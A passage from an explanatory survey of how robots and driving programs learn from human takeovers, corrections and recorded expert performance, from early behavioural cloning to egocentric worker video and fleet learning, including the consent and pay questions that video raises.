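Suppose that at step 8 the policy gives hard braking a probability of 0.1 and keeping its speed a probability of 0.4. With β at 1, the part inside the logarithm is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2, and the loss is 1.61. If training makes the two actions equally likely, the loss falls to 0.69, and it keeps falling as braking becomes more likely than keeping speed.

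This is a weaker claim than calling the driver's action correct, because hard braking at step 8 can be better than carrying on and still be a poor way to deal with a drifting car. It compares only two actions at step 8, so it doesn't evaluate step 6. The comparison requires the truck to log what it would have done at step 8 if the driver hadn't taken over.

Cai and colleagues extend each comparison forward in time. They predict where the machine would have gone if it had carried on, and assume that the person would still prefer her action there. With a prediction horizon of two steps, the program would also treat hard braking as the preferred action in predicted steps 9 and 10. They prove a bound on how far the policy falls short of the human. The bound reflects a trade-off, because a short horizon misses dangerous situations and a long one applies the person's action where she might no longer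 choose it.

That extension goes in the wrong direction to reach step 6, but the display in their design may help. It shows the supervisor the machine's predicted path, so the supervisor can step in before anything has gone wrong. If it shows the path far enough ahead, the driver will have enough warning to act in time despite the two-step delay.

This is how the ten steps come out:

| Reading | Steps 1–5 | Step 6 (the mistake) | Step 7 | Steps 8–10 |
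|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | Unused | Unused | Unused | Copy her braking |
| Penalty | 0 | 0 at first, lower after many runs | −1 | 0 |
| Acceptable or not, last step flagged | Acceptable | Acceptable | Bad | Her braking beats every alternative |
| Acceptable or not, last two steps flagged | Acceptable | Bad | Bad | Her braking beats every alternative |
| Preference | Unused | Unused | Unused | Her braking beats keeping speed |

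Developers can use more than one. Cai and colleagues add the ordinary copying loss to their preference loss, and Spencer and colleagues use both the driver's actions and her timing.

### How far the penalty reading can go

Luo and colleagues offer a guarantee for their method. It treats a supervisor as having two abilities: how well she acts, and how well she judges. Let V be the total discounted reward that a way of acting earns on the real task, with V* the best possible. Then

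V* − V(learned) ≤ min[V* − V(judge), V* − V(expert)] + δε/(1 − γ)

V(expert) is the value of her own actions, and V(judge) is the value of the standard she judges by. The last term combines the margin δ she tolerates before stepping in, the rate ε at which the learned policy's actions differ from hers or from her standard, and the discount γ. Suppose the best possible value is 10, her standard is worth 9 and her own actions are worth 6. The learned policy then falls short of the best possible value by at most 1 plus the last term. For DAgger, the 1 becomes 4, because DAgger's bound depends on how well she handles the machine herself.

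This would help trades in which people recognise good work that they can no longer do, or could never do by remote control. But the guarantee assumes a supervisor who steps in with a fixed high probability, such as 95%, when her own action would beat the machine's by more than δ according to her standard, and with the remaining 5% probability otherwise. Under that rule, a machine that acts exactly as she does is interrupted only by chance, so training it to avoid takeovers doesn't push it to improve on her. The stronger guarantee also assumes that V(judge) is known, and it can't be worked out from a takeover log.

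In simulation, the method nevertheless far outperformed weak experts, which were programs that followed the assumed rule. A score of 100 is the reference level for good performance on each task.

| Task, and the expert's own score | Penalty, expert's timing | Penalty, random timing | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand, about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking, about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
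| One-legged hopping, about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The gap in results between expert and random timing indicates how much the expert's judgment matters. The gap was very large for walking, where random takeovers were nearly useless. For hopping, random timing produced most of the improvement, so much of it must come from reinforcement learning itself. When Luo and colleagues made the simulated judge's standard worse, the learned policies also got worse.

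A person then supervised a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in about 20 minutes, and succeeded in every test. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success. So takeovers by a real person can provide enough information for the method to work, although these two tasks don't show whether the person's judgment was better than her handling.

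### What the quiet steps add

Spencer and colleagues argue that a program that learns only from corrections may become excellent at recovering from mistakes without learning to avoid them. For example, it might repeatedly swerve towards a wall and then recover.

The comparison used a one-tenth-scale model car with a human supervisor. To learn a right turn without collisions, HG-DAgger needed 223 samples of human control and Expert Intervention Learning needed 311. Behavioural cloning still hadn't learned it after 1,680. Using the steps where the human didn't intervene therefore saved no human effort on this measure, but it made the driving smoother. The final HG-DAgger policy had a jerkiness score of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for the human.

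The supervisor had instructions to step in as consistently as possible, based on collisions and jerky steering. Few drivers would be that consistent in ordinary work. When Spencer and colleagues used a simulated expert that scored similar-looking situations very differently, the policies learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. In another simulation, an expert that stepped in very readily kept the machine away from the mistakes it needed to learn from, while one that was very slow to step in hardly taught it anything.

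### A model of the supervisor

Rather than fix one meaning for silence, developers can try to model how a person decides to step in. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, use a probit model, which turns a difference in value into a probability through the bell curve. In their notation Q is a value, so higher is better, the opposite of Spencer and colleagues' convention. The probability of an intervention is

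P(intervene) = Φ(Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_m)] − c)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Q(s, a_h) is the value of what the person would do, E[Q(s, a_m)] is the value she expects from the machine's action, and c is the effort of stepping in. She has to decide before she sees the machine's next action, so her decision depends on what she expects it to do.

Suppose braking is worth 3 to the truck driver, she expects the truck's next action to be worth 1, and c is 1.5. The sum is 3 − 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so she takes over with a probability of 69%. If she trusts the truck more and expects its next action to be worth 2.5, the probability falls to 16%, even if the truck is about to do the same thing.

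Korkmaz and Bıyık train two neural networks together, one for the policy and one for the person's expectations of the machine. They assume the person picks actions by the same exponential choice rule as before, so differences in value equal differences in the log probabilities of her actions. This lets them fit the model without a reward function. In a study where ten people aged 20 to 28 supervised a robot arm, the model predicted interventions better than a plain neural network did, and better than always guessing "no intervention".

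The model is based only on the current moment, although people may wait to see whether a machine recovers. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that people tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, which doesn't fit such a model. The model also assumes that the person's expectations are accurate, and the developers set c by hand for each task.

### What a log cannot settle

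**Silence.** A driver who leaves the truck alone may approve of what it is doing, may not be looking, or may trust it to correct itself. With the numbers above, she stays silent 31% of the time when she expects an action worth 1 and 93% of the time when she expects one as good as her own, so a single silent step is three times as likely in the second case. If she looks at the road only half the time, the figures rise to 65% and 97%, and a silent step is only about one and a half times as likely. A program that doesn't account for how often she looks will treat her silence as stronger evidence than it is.

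Trust and effort are also hard to tell apart. A driver who expects the truck to take an action worth 1 and finds takeovers awkward (c = 1.5) steps in 69% of the time, as does a driver who expects an action worth 2 and finds takeovers easy (c = 0.5). Their logs could look the same, even though the first driver trusts the truck much less.

**Delay.** The ten-step example works because the delay is known to be two steps. A real log records only the time of the takeover. The driver might have reacted slowly to step 6 or quickly to step 7, or she might have seen the problem at step 4 and given the truck a chance to fix it. Her delay probably also varies with tiredness and traffic. Spencer and colleagues flagged the last 15 steps on their model car, a number based on how far ahead the car planned, which mattered more in their setting than the person's reaction time. Kelly and colleagues say that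 HG-DAgger is unsuitable for domains where people can't spot and react to danger quickly.

**Missing cues.** Imagine 100 occasions on which the truck keeps its speed beside a slightly drifting car. In 20 of them the other driver glances at an exit sign, and the truck driver takes over. No sensor records the glance, so all 100 look alike in the log:

- Under the correct-label reading, the program has 20 examples of braking and no record of why she didn't brake in the other 80 cases.
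- Under the penalty reading, keeping speed gets an average reward of −0.2 on all 100 occasions. If easing off never leads to a takeover, the truck will ease off beside every such car, unless the driver also steps in when it dawdles.
- Under the acceptable-or-not reading, the same action in the same situation has to be both above and below the limit B.
- Under the preference reading, the program has 20 comparisons in favour of braking and none against it.

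More driving won't help with any of these, for the same reason that more drone footage didn't help in Zhang and colleagues' tail-light example.

Engineers could reduce some of the uncertainty by planting faults at known moments in a simulator and measuring each driver's typical reaction time and how many faults she misses. The results would give them a rough idea of how strongly her not intervening suggests that nothing is wrong. The test wouldn't reveal a cue that no sensor records, though an interview might.

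## Experiments that copy recorded expert performance

Engineers were training programs on recordings of skilled people long before Ross and colleagues worked out how fast such a program's errors can grow. The British AI researcher Donald Michie named the method behavioural cloning and promoted it as a way to capture skill that experts could not put into words. Urbančič and Bratko (1995) justified it in *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja* by noting that people who control fast-moving systems can show their skill but are unaware of many of their own reactions.

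### Balancing a pole

Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie gave the first demonstration of copying recorded performance in 1990, using a standard test problem in control engineering. The operator pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged to it from falling. Researchers call a policy learned from such recordings a clone. The clone controlled the pole more cleanly than the operator had, which Michie called the clean-up effect.

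A later pole-balancing experiment comes close to directly comparing telling with showing. In *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, Bratko describes eight students who practised on a simulated cart running at an eighth of its normal speed. They saw four moving bars, didn't know they were controlling a cart, and had 150 attempts to bring it to rest in the right place.

Two students who had succeeded at least once then tried to write a program that copied their own performance. After about a week, none of their programs could finish the task, although a one-line formula from control theory can. The students said some of their decisions were reflexes. They had also relied on how long a bar had been moving in the same direction, which the program's inputs didn't include.

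Later, one of the two gave a learning program 20 seconds of his own recorded balancing, and it produced several working controllers. The comparison with his handwritten attempts is uneven, because by then he knew what the bars stood for, and he took special care to demonstrate cleanly and adjusted the program's settings. But the program had only the same four inputs as those attempts, so better information doesn't explain its success.

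The clone didn't balance the pole the way the student did. He usually kept pushing in one direction for five to eight time steps, while the clone changed direction about five times as often. Bratko then replaced the numbers in the log with things a person can see, such as which way the pole is leaning and turning, and added the direction of the previous push. The learning program now found a strategy that a beginner could follow, such as continuing to push left while the pole is turning left. With more rules that Bratko found by experiment, this controller moved much as the student had, and it coped well with new starting positions. The first clone had matched only the student's results, but changing the inputs produced one from the same recordings that probably matched his method too.

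### Flying by decision tree

Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, took on a longer task, using the flight-simulator log of about 90,000 events. The flight plan had seven stages, from take-off through two turns to landing. They built a separate autopilot from each person's flights:

1. They cut each flight into its seven stages.
2. For each stage, a learning program built four decision trees, one each for the elevators, ailerons, thrust and flaps. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the instrument readings that ends in a control setting.
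3. They pruned the trees, removing more and more branches until the plane could no longer fly properly, and kept the smallest trees that still worked.
4. They put the trees into the simulator with the same delay they had assumed for the pilot, and averaged the outputs so that the stick couldn't jump from one position to another.

One pilot's take-off tree for the elevators has only two tests. If the nose is more than 4 degrees up, the tree levels the stick. If the nose is lower and the plane is moving, the tree pulls the stick back hard. Because of the delay, the nose usually ended up at 11 degrees, close to where the pilot had put it.

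The autopilot could fly the whole flight plan, and very smoothly. Sammut explains that a pilot's log contains slips and corrections made after moments of inattention, and that pruning the tree seems to remove them. Pruning should remove only irregular errors. If a pilot makes the same mistake at the same point in every flight, the tree will copy it as part of the skill.

Only the stick-and-throttle part of the autopilot came from the log. The researchers wrote the flight plan and the code for switching between stages themselves. This division is sensible because a pilot can state a flight plan but not how she moves the stick.

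### Cranes and a telephone factory

Urbančič and Bratko chose a container crane, in which the load hangs from a trolley by a rope and swings whenever the trolley changes speed. Beginners slow down and wait for the swinging to stop. An experienced operator gets the trolley moving, slows it so the load swings ahead, then catches up with the load just above the target.

Twelve volunteers learned to control a crane on a simulator. Six saw a picture of the crane. The other six saw only instrument readings and didn't know they were controlling a crane, yet they did just as well. This suggests that the skill doesn't depend on picturing the machine.

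The operators also wrote instructions for teaching a novice or programming a controller. According to Bratko, no program based on these instructions worked. One operator gave exact forces but timed them with phrases like "a little before the next minimum". Clones trained on the logs did work, and some outperformed the people they copied.

The volunteers learned to operate the crane for the study and weren't domain experts. Cloning was also easier in the simulator than it would be on a dock, because the computer could log the numbers behind everything on the screen, giving the clone all the volunteers' visual cues. A real crane driver also reacts to gusts of wind, the feel of the cab and people signalling from the ground.

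In an early study, Kerr and Kibira copied a skilled scheduler who assigned workers to stations at a telephone factory. They recorded the scheduler's decisions over 200 shifts in a simulation of the plant, built a program to imitate them, and tested it on 25 simulated shifts with random disturbances. It got significantly more phones through the line than a conventional optimisation program and did at least as well as the scheduler. This is better evidence than a close match with the scheduler's choices would have been, because the factory's goal is to finish phones.

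### Why the early clones broke, and a repair

The flying and crane clones were brittle, performing poorly when disturbed or started from a different position. Bratko notes that the methods also couldn't guarantee a working clone from a given log. Michie and Rui Camacho had cloned a pilot's control of a simulated F-16 fighter, and Camacho and Brazdil (2001) report in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones* that this clone lacked robustness too.

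Part of the problem was the usual lack of recovery examples, since a pilot flying level in still air has little to correct. Arentz added random disturbances to the flight simulator, which forced the pilot to keep correcting, and the resulting clones performed much better in varied conditions.

The clones also had no representation of what the pilot was trying to achieve. Suppose a pilot at 1,900 feet wants to be at 2,000 and pulls the stick back slightly. A plain clone learns to pull back at 1,900 feet, which is the wrong thing to do if the next flight plan calls for 1,500. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, therefore split the learning into two tasks. In the altitude example, they would be:

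- **Goals:** given the present height and the target, what climb rate does the pilot want?
- **Actions:** which stick and throttle settings produce that climb rate?

A new target height then changes the goal but not the effect of the controls. Separating the two should also make more recordings useful, because even a clumsy flight shows how the plane responds to the stick.

Stirling went back to asking the expert, but for something easier to put into words, a rating from 0 to 1 of how directly each control affects each goal. A program then worked out what to do for every combination of deviations and broken controls, and condensed the results into rules. The method successfully controlled a simulated steel-rolling mill. So operators who can't describe their own reactions may still be able to say what each control is for.

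Camacho and Brazdil repaired the F-16 clone along similar lines. They gave it explicit targets for heading, height and bank angle. One tree decided whether anything needed correcting and another decided by how much, and the clone then waited to see the effect before correcting again. One of the two researchers flew 90 level left turns with varying targets, and they used half of these to build the clone. It then flew all 90 missions successfully. These are the average deviations from the targets on the other half:

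| | Height | Climb rate | Bank angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | 21 feet | 194 feet per minute | 0.71° |
| Clone with simple trees | 34 feet | 94 feet per minute | 0.5° |
| Clone with formulas in its trees | 14 feet | 104 feet per minute | 0.4° |

The clean-up effect is clear, at least for climb rate and bank angle. But the test covered a single manoeuvre, and a mission counted as successful if the plane didn't crash. Camacho and Brazdil also switched off the view of the landscape, which made the pilot less likely to use cues the computer wasn't recording, but a nurse on a ward or a trucker on a motorway can't work with their surroundings hidden.

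### One intended path from several imperfect flights

Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates and Andrew Ng at Stanford moved the idea of learning an expert's goal from simulation to a real radio-controlled helicopter. They wanted it to perform aerobatics that few people can fly. Their expert pilot demonstrated each manoeuvre several times but never perfectly. A loop might drift sideways, or a flip might come late.

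In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (2008), they treated every flight as an imperfect attempt at the same hidden path:

z(t+1) = f(z(t)) + noise

y(k, j) = z(τ(k, j)) + noise

Here z(t) is the helicopter's intended state at time t, including its position, speed and orientation, and f is a model of its physics. The term y(k, j) is the j-th reading from flight k, and τ(k, j) is the time on the intended path that this reading corresponds to.

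Neither the path nor the timings are known at the start, so the program makes a first estimate of the path, stretches or squeezes each flight's timeline to fit it, estimates the path again, and repeats. Without this alignment, averaging the flights can produce a path that nobody flew. Suppose the pilot begins a half-second roll onto the helicopter's back at 4.0 seconds in one flight and at 4.5 seconds in another. At 4.5 seconds, the helicopter is upside down in the first flight and upright in the second, so averaging the two roll angles puts it on its side.

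The researchers could also add their own knowledge, such as that a loop should stay in one vertical plane. They used the aligned flights to find where the physics model was regularly wrong and corrected it for each part of the manoeuvre. A controller then computed its own commands for following the path. The pilot's flights therefore provided a goal and some information about the helicopter, rather than a list of reactions.

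The helicopter flew loops, flips, rolls and a complete airshow, and did better than the pilot's demonstrations each time. This is some of the strongest evidence for the method, since the demonstrator was a domain expert and the test was real flight. The method assumes that the pilot's errors scatter around the path he intended. If he drifts left in every loop, the estimated path will too, unless someone tells the program that it shouldn't. It is also harder to assume a single intended path when the demonstrators differ in skill.

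### A surgical robot that follows instructions

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied cloning to the part of gallbladder removal where a surgeon clips and cuts the duct and artery. The design again separates goals from actions, but here the goals are sentences in ordinary language. A high-level policy selects an instruction, which can be the next task or a correction, and a low-level policy turns it into movements of the robot's arms.

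A surgeon can correct the robot by speaking to it, without taking over the controls. Periop Leader (2025) gives "move the left arm a bit to the left" as an example of a spoken command that the robot followed. Such corrections could also serve as training data, much like the expert's answers in DAgger.

The training data came from 17 hours of captioned video of operations on dead animals, according to heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently*. Heise online says researchers at Johns Hopkins University performed the operations, while Electronics360 says surgeons did. If they were researchers without surgical training, the robot copied people who knew the steps but lacked a surgeon's expertise.

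Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders it hadn't seen before, all outside a living body. It succeeded on all eight without human help, but took longer than a surgeon would. Eight is a small sample, and a robot that fails 30% of the time would still succeed on all eight about 6% of the time. Dead tissue also doesn't bleed, and there was no patient whose recovery could show whether the work was good.

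Later results suggest that policies trained to copy surgical demonstrations can still fail when conditions change. In *SurgVIL* (2026), a policy trained on 500 demonstrations of a needle task succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts on a practice pad but only 1 of 20 on pig liver and gallbladder tissue. Doubling the demonstrations to 1,000 raised successes on the pad to 19, but the policy failed every attempt on pig tissue. When the second 500 examples came from more varied surgical videos instead, it succeeded 17 times on the pad and 10 times on the tissue.

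*Open-H-Embodiment* (2026) reports a model trained on a large collection of medical-robot data. It averaged about 64% across the 29 subtasks needed to stitch a piece of pork belly, and did worst at cutting.

### Filming people at work

Varied robot recordings are expensive to collect. It took 50 people a year to record the 350 hours in DROID, a well-known robot dataset. Companies have therefore started filming people doing their ordinary jobs with head-mounted cameras.

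NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a textile factory in Karur, in southern India, where three men hand out cameras and smart glasses to the workers. Shoba Kirubakaran, who has worked there for ten years, wears a camera while she packs aprons into plastic. Objectways, a local company, collects this kind of footage and sells it to AI developers.

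Some collections are now very large, such as Egocentric-100K, which contains 100,405 hours of manual labour. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller but more varied dataset from the company Hub Labs, with 10,124 hours from 12,227 people in 30 categories of work. In one recording, a watchmaker assembles and oils a watch movement. The typical contributor recorded only about 21 minutes, so the dataset contains little of any one person's work.

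### What the video holds and lacks

A head camera records the worker's hands, tools and materials, and the order of the steps. Hub Labs' phones also log movement 100 times a second. But neither the camera nor the motion sensor measures how hard the worker presses or what the worker's hands feel.

Processing the video for training removes still more information. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the action at each moment with 16 numbers, eight for each hand. Of those eight, three give the wrist's position, four its orientation, and one how open the hand is. Holding a plate gently and squeezing it hard can produce the same 16 numbers. An Objectways employee similarly told NPR that a robot that has learned to grip steel plates might smash a ceramic one.

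Recordings also leave out smell. A mechanic may stop an engine because she smells burning oil, but as in the tail-light problem, the video won't show why she stopped it.

Intentions are harder still to recover. A packer may put an apron aside because it has a flaw or because it belongs to a different order. The written descriptions in HubEgo-100K are machine-generated, so any such reasons they give are guesses. The dataset's labels cover the kind of action, its difficulty and the setting, but not how well the person did the job.

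Cleaning the footage can also remove some evidence of the worker's judgment. Ma and colleagues discard clips in which the hands are still for more than about 30% of the time. Amirian and colleagues keep only the parts where the hands are doing the named task, and cut out screens and documents to protect privacy. These choices are sensible for teaching a robot to move its hands, but an experienced worker who stops to listen to a machine or read a gauge may be relying most on her judgment at that moment.

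### Whether the footage improves robots

Video of human hands improves robots' general ability to handle objects. Developers normally use it for pretraining, in which a model learns broad patterns before it trains on the robot's own data. In *EgoScale* (2026), real robots did consistently better as human video increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. *HumanScale* (2026) found that increasing the video from 100 to 5,000 hours steadily reduced the error in predicting recorded robot actions. That is an open-loop measure, so it is weaker evidence than a robot completing a task.

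In closed-loop tests, Ma and colleagues found that adding 45,900 hours of human video to a model trained on 14,600 hours of robot recordings raised its average success on 20 real tasks from 20.0% to 30.5%, with no further training. They also trained a different model on the robot's own tasks after pretraining, then tested it with a changed tablecloth and lighting. Pretraining on human video raised that model's success on four tasks from 2.5% to 67.5%. In simulation, gains came faster when the range of tasks and scenes grew along with the hours than when only the hours grew.

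Whether the video helps at all can depend on how developers turn it into training labels. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) compares estimated hand movements with two versions of a "latent action" method, in which a program learns its own compact code for what changes from one frame to the next. Each number below is a real robot's success rate over 60 attempts.

| Labels used | No video | 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
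|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated hand movements | 55% | 58% | 75% | 55% |
| Latent actions, earlier version | 55% | 62% | 75% | 77% |
| Latent actions, new version | 55% | 63% | 80% | 85% |

With hand-movement labels, using 5,000 hours of video worked no better than using none. Some of the drop in performance may be noise, because the success rate on one of the three tasks, which involved a cup, rose from 50% to 100% and then fell to 40%. The steady rise with the new version is more convincing.

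None of these results shows that the robots learned a trade. Over 80% of the video used by Ma and colleagues came from the internet, and the tasks in *LAPT-Scale* involved a mouse pad, headphones and a cup. Amirian and colleagues haven't yet published a robot test of their skilled-work footage. In a good experiment, researchers would film novices and experienced workers doing the same job for the same number of hours, train a robot on each set of footage, and have people in the trade inspect the robots' work. Until someone does this, there is little reason to think that Kirubakaran's ten years of practice make her footage more useful than a newcomer's.

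### Pay, consent and holding back

Kirubakaran earns $90 a month. She told NPR that this was the third time she had been told to wear a camera and that nobody had explained why. She learned from NPR's reporter that the recordings were for training robots. Some workers sign up because they get paid by the hour for the footage, but many others appear to be in her position. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, which studies how technology affects people, calls this "exploitation of labor".

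The American staffing company Instawork pays market vendors in Bengaluru to film their work. But Kava and Sigamany (2026) report in *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* that workers complained of shifting pay.

Objectways' chief executive, Ravi Shankar, says his Indian clients want robots for jobs they can't fill, such as tapping rubber trees, dusting solar panels in remote places and removing the stems from chillies. He and Kapoor both expect robots to cost more than human workers in India. These are reasonable answers to the fear that robots will soon take over Indian factories, but they don't address the complaint about consent. They are also less reassuring for workers elsewhere, because Objectways also collects data for foreign clients who want robots to do repetitive industrial jobs.

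Workers who know what the footage is for have a reason to hold back. The sociologist Donald Roy, who worked in an American machine shop in the 1940s, found that machinists on piecework deliberately limited their output because they expected the company to cut the rate per piece if they earned too much. No published study seems to have measured whether workers similarly hold back when wearing head cameras.

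If workers hold back what they know, the recordings would probably lose mostly tacit judgment. A packer can't easily hide how she folds an apron, but a mechanic could follow the manual and leave out the quick check she usually uses to find the fault. Her hands would stay in view and on task, so the footage would pass the usual filters. A company can reduce this risk by not telling workers what the recordings are for, which gives it a bad incentive not to ask for consent. Such secrecy may not work for much longer in India, where a video of textile workers wearing the cameras went viral in April 2026.

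## Robot experiments with human interventions

Recordings of people at work rarely show how to recover from a robot's mistakes, so researchers have also run experiments in which a person watches the robot and corrects it. In most of these experiments, a robot arm works at a table, and the person often steers it with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves the robot's hand when pushed or twisted.

### Weighting the steps around a takeover

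*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system for robots that learn while doing useful work. An operator watches every run and steps in when necessary, so the job always gets finished. Meanwhile, the system retrains the policy on all the data from earlier rounds.

The training is behavioural cloning with a weight on each step. The program looks for the policy π that maximises

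Σ w(c) · log π(a | s)

where a is the action in situation s, and the weight w depends on c, the kind of step:

- the person's steps during an intervention get a high weight, because they come from the places where the robot needs help;
- the robot's steps just before an intervention get a low weight, because they were probably mistakes;
- the robot's other steps and the original demonstrations fall in between.

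Like Spencer and colleagues' method, Sirius uses both what the person did and when. But Sirius only gives the suspect steps less weight, while Spencer and colleagues' program learns to avoid them.

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated and two real tasks that needed precise contact with objects. Its success rates were 8% higher than the best earlier method's in simulation and 27% higher on the real robot. Some competing methods tried to learn the value of each action from the stored runs but did poorly, and Liu and colleagues point out that every stored run had ended in success, thanks to the operator. Sirius did at least as well when it could store only 15% of the data, so much of an intervention log may be redundant.

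Later systems require less monitoring by the operator. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) extends Sirius to 12 simulated and 10 real tasks, and uses past interventions to train software that predicts trouble and alerts the operator. *ARMADA* (2025) also detects failures automatically. Over three rounds, its human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, but ARMADA needed more help in the first round, so its rate had more room to fall. Where a person decides when to step in, the rate can also fall simply because she has come to trust the robot.

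### Takeovers as preferences in a driving simulator

Cai and colleagues' method, which treats each takeover as a preference and extends it to predicted future steps, has had a test with real people. They supervised a simulated car in heavy traffic, using an Xbox controller and a display of the car's predicted path over the next second. These are some of the results on test drives without a supervisor:

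| Method | Steps under human control | Drives completed |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 20,000 | 0% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 6,900 | 1% |
| Best earlier intervention method | 4,900 | 46% |
| Cai and colleagues | 2,900 | 76% |
| Human driver | – | 95% |

Each intervention method had 10,000 training steps in total. Expert Intervention Learning had worked well on a model car but scored 1% here, so good results on one task may not carry over to others.

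In further tests, a driving program replaced the human supervisor. The full method completed 81% of drives. Copying the corrections alone gave 42%, and using the preferences alone gave 4%, presumably because a comparison identifies the worse action without demonstrating how to drive. When the researchers replaced the car's rejected actions with random ones, success fell to 38%. Training therefore works better when it uses the exact actions the supervisor rejected, as well as what the supervisor did instead.

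However, the substitute supervisor followed a simple rule, taking over whenever the predicted path led to a crash, left the road or was too slow. The method's two robot-arm tasks, wiping a table and placing a ring over a peg, also used programs as supervisors. These tests show that takeovers can convey a rule somebody has already written down, which is easier than conveying a judgment nobody can state. Cai and colleagues also assume that the supervisor always knows the best correction and performs it accurately.

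### Adding a success signal

A robot can also practise by reinforcement learning, with the corrections as examples to learn from. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, call their version HIL-SERL. Some of the same researchers developed RLIF, the method that penalises the machine's last action before a takeover. HIL-SERL works as follows:

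1. An operator records about 20 to 30 demonstrations.
2. The researchers train a classifier to recognise a finished task. It gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else.
3. The robot practises, and the operator takes over with a SpaceMouse when she thinks it needs help.
4. The program stores the robot's steps in one collection and the demonstrations in another. Corrections go into both.
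5. The learner draws half of each training batch from each collection. Because the demonstration collection is smaller, a correction comes up more often than an ordinary robot step.

The robot receives no reward or penalty for the takeover itself. The takeover adds useful examples to the data, and the success signal determines their value.

The tasks included fitting parts to a computer motherboard, assembling an IKEA shelf, flipping an object in a pan and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the robots succeeded almost every time. They succeeded on average about twice as often as robots trained by imitation learning with the same amount of human data, and they worked 1.8 times as fast. On almost all tasks they were also faster than people.

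Reinforcement learning can improve on a human's correction because it compares results. Suppose success is worth 1, and each step needed to reach it multiplies that value by 0.99. A correction that leads to success in 20 steps is worth 0.82. If the robot later finds a way to succeed in 12 steps, worth 0.89, it shifts towards that. Behavioural cloning would keep reproducing the 20-step version. A mediocre correction is still useful, because without it the robot might never reach the goal and get any reward to learn from.

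RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections from expert remote operators. *π*0.6* (2025) describes how RECAP improves a vision-language-action model, a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. RECAP estimates whether each action led to a better or worse result than expected, labels the action accordingly, and trains the model with these labels. The robot then runs with the label set to "better".

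The robots folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made drinks with a professional espresso machine. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. Making espresso is close to a real trade, but these figures measure whether the robot completes the task, not how the coffee tastes, which a barista would also check.

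### When the controls get in the way

A correction may be poor even if the person knows what the robot should do. The clearest example is *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and several universities, in which people corrected a humanoid robot as it erased a whiteboard or put bread in a toaster. One person watched for problems and paused the robot. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset then matched their posture to the robot's, took control through motion capture and finished the task.

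Even highly skilled operators hesitated at first or pulled the hand back. They couldn't feel what the robot was touching, and its body didn't move quite like theirs. The researchers therefore divide each run into three stages: the robot's own attempt, the operator's adaptation, and the recovery. The rewards are:

- −1 for each ordinary step;
- −500 if the robot fails on its own;
- −500 at the end of the adaptation stage;
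- 0 on success.

For each step, the program adds up the rewards from that step to the end of the run. The totals for all steps before the end of adaptation, including the operator's fumbling, therefore contain the 500-point penalty, while the totals for the recovery don't. HG-DAgger, which copies whatever the person does after taking over, would treat both the fumbling and the recovery as good examples.

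The program also estimates values optimistically. Suppose a situation has led equally often to a total of −100, when the operator fumbled, and −20, when the recovery went well. The average is −60, but if the program gives results above its estimate nine times as much weight as those below, the estimate rises to −28. The program then compares actions with a good recovery instead of an average one.

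Over three rounds, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% on the whiteboard task and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster task. HG-DAgger did worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations, and its robot often moved hesitantly. The operators could presumably erase a whiteboard easily by hand, but the controls kept them from using much of that skill, and HG-DAgger trained the robot on the less skilled movements that resulted.

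*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of robots from the company AgiBot, deals with hesitation more simply. It trained shared policies on fleets of up to 96 two-armed robots. In the first phase, the robots learned from demonstrations and then from operators' corrections. Training used only stretches of about a second that were entirely under human control, and skipped the start of each takeover, when operators tended to hesitate or move abruptly.

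A second filter limited the effect of the roughly 5 to 10% of samples where the policy's prediction was furthest from the person's action. The researchers acknowledge that a large difference doesn't prove the person was wrong. This filter is risky for capturing tacit judgment, because a master's most unusual move would look much like a slip.

In the second phase, the robots improved without further human corrections. Operators only reset the scene and marked each run as a success or failure. When a run failed, the program took a segment of about three seconds from just before the end, searched the whole fleet's successful runs for similar moments, and trained more often on what the robots had done in those moments.

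The researchers tested each policy in 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data. Six people also did each task by remote control, with 20 attempts each. These are the success rates:

| Task | Demonstrations only | Plus human corrections | Plus the fleet's own successes | People using remote control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding clothes | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
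| Charging a phone | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |
| Average | 36.3% | 81.0% | 97.3% | 80.7% |

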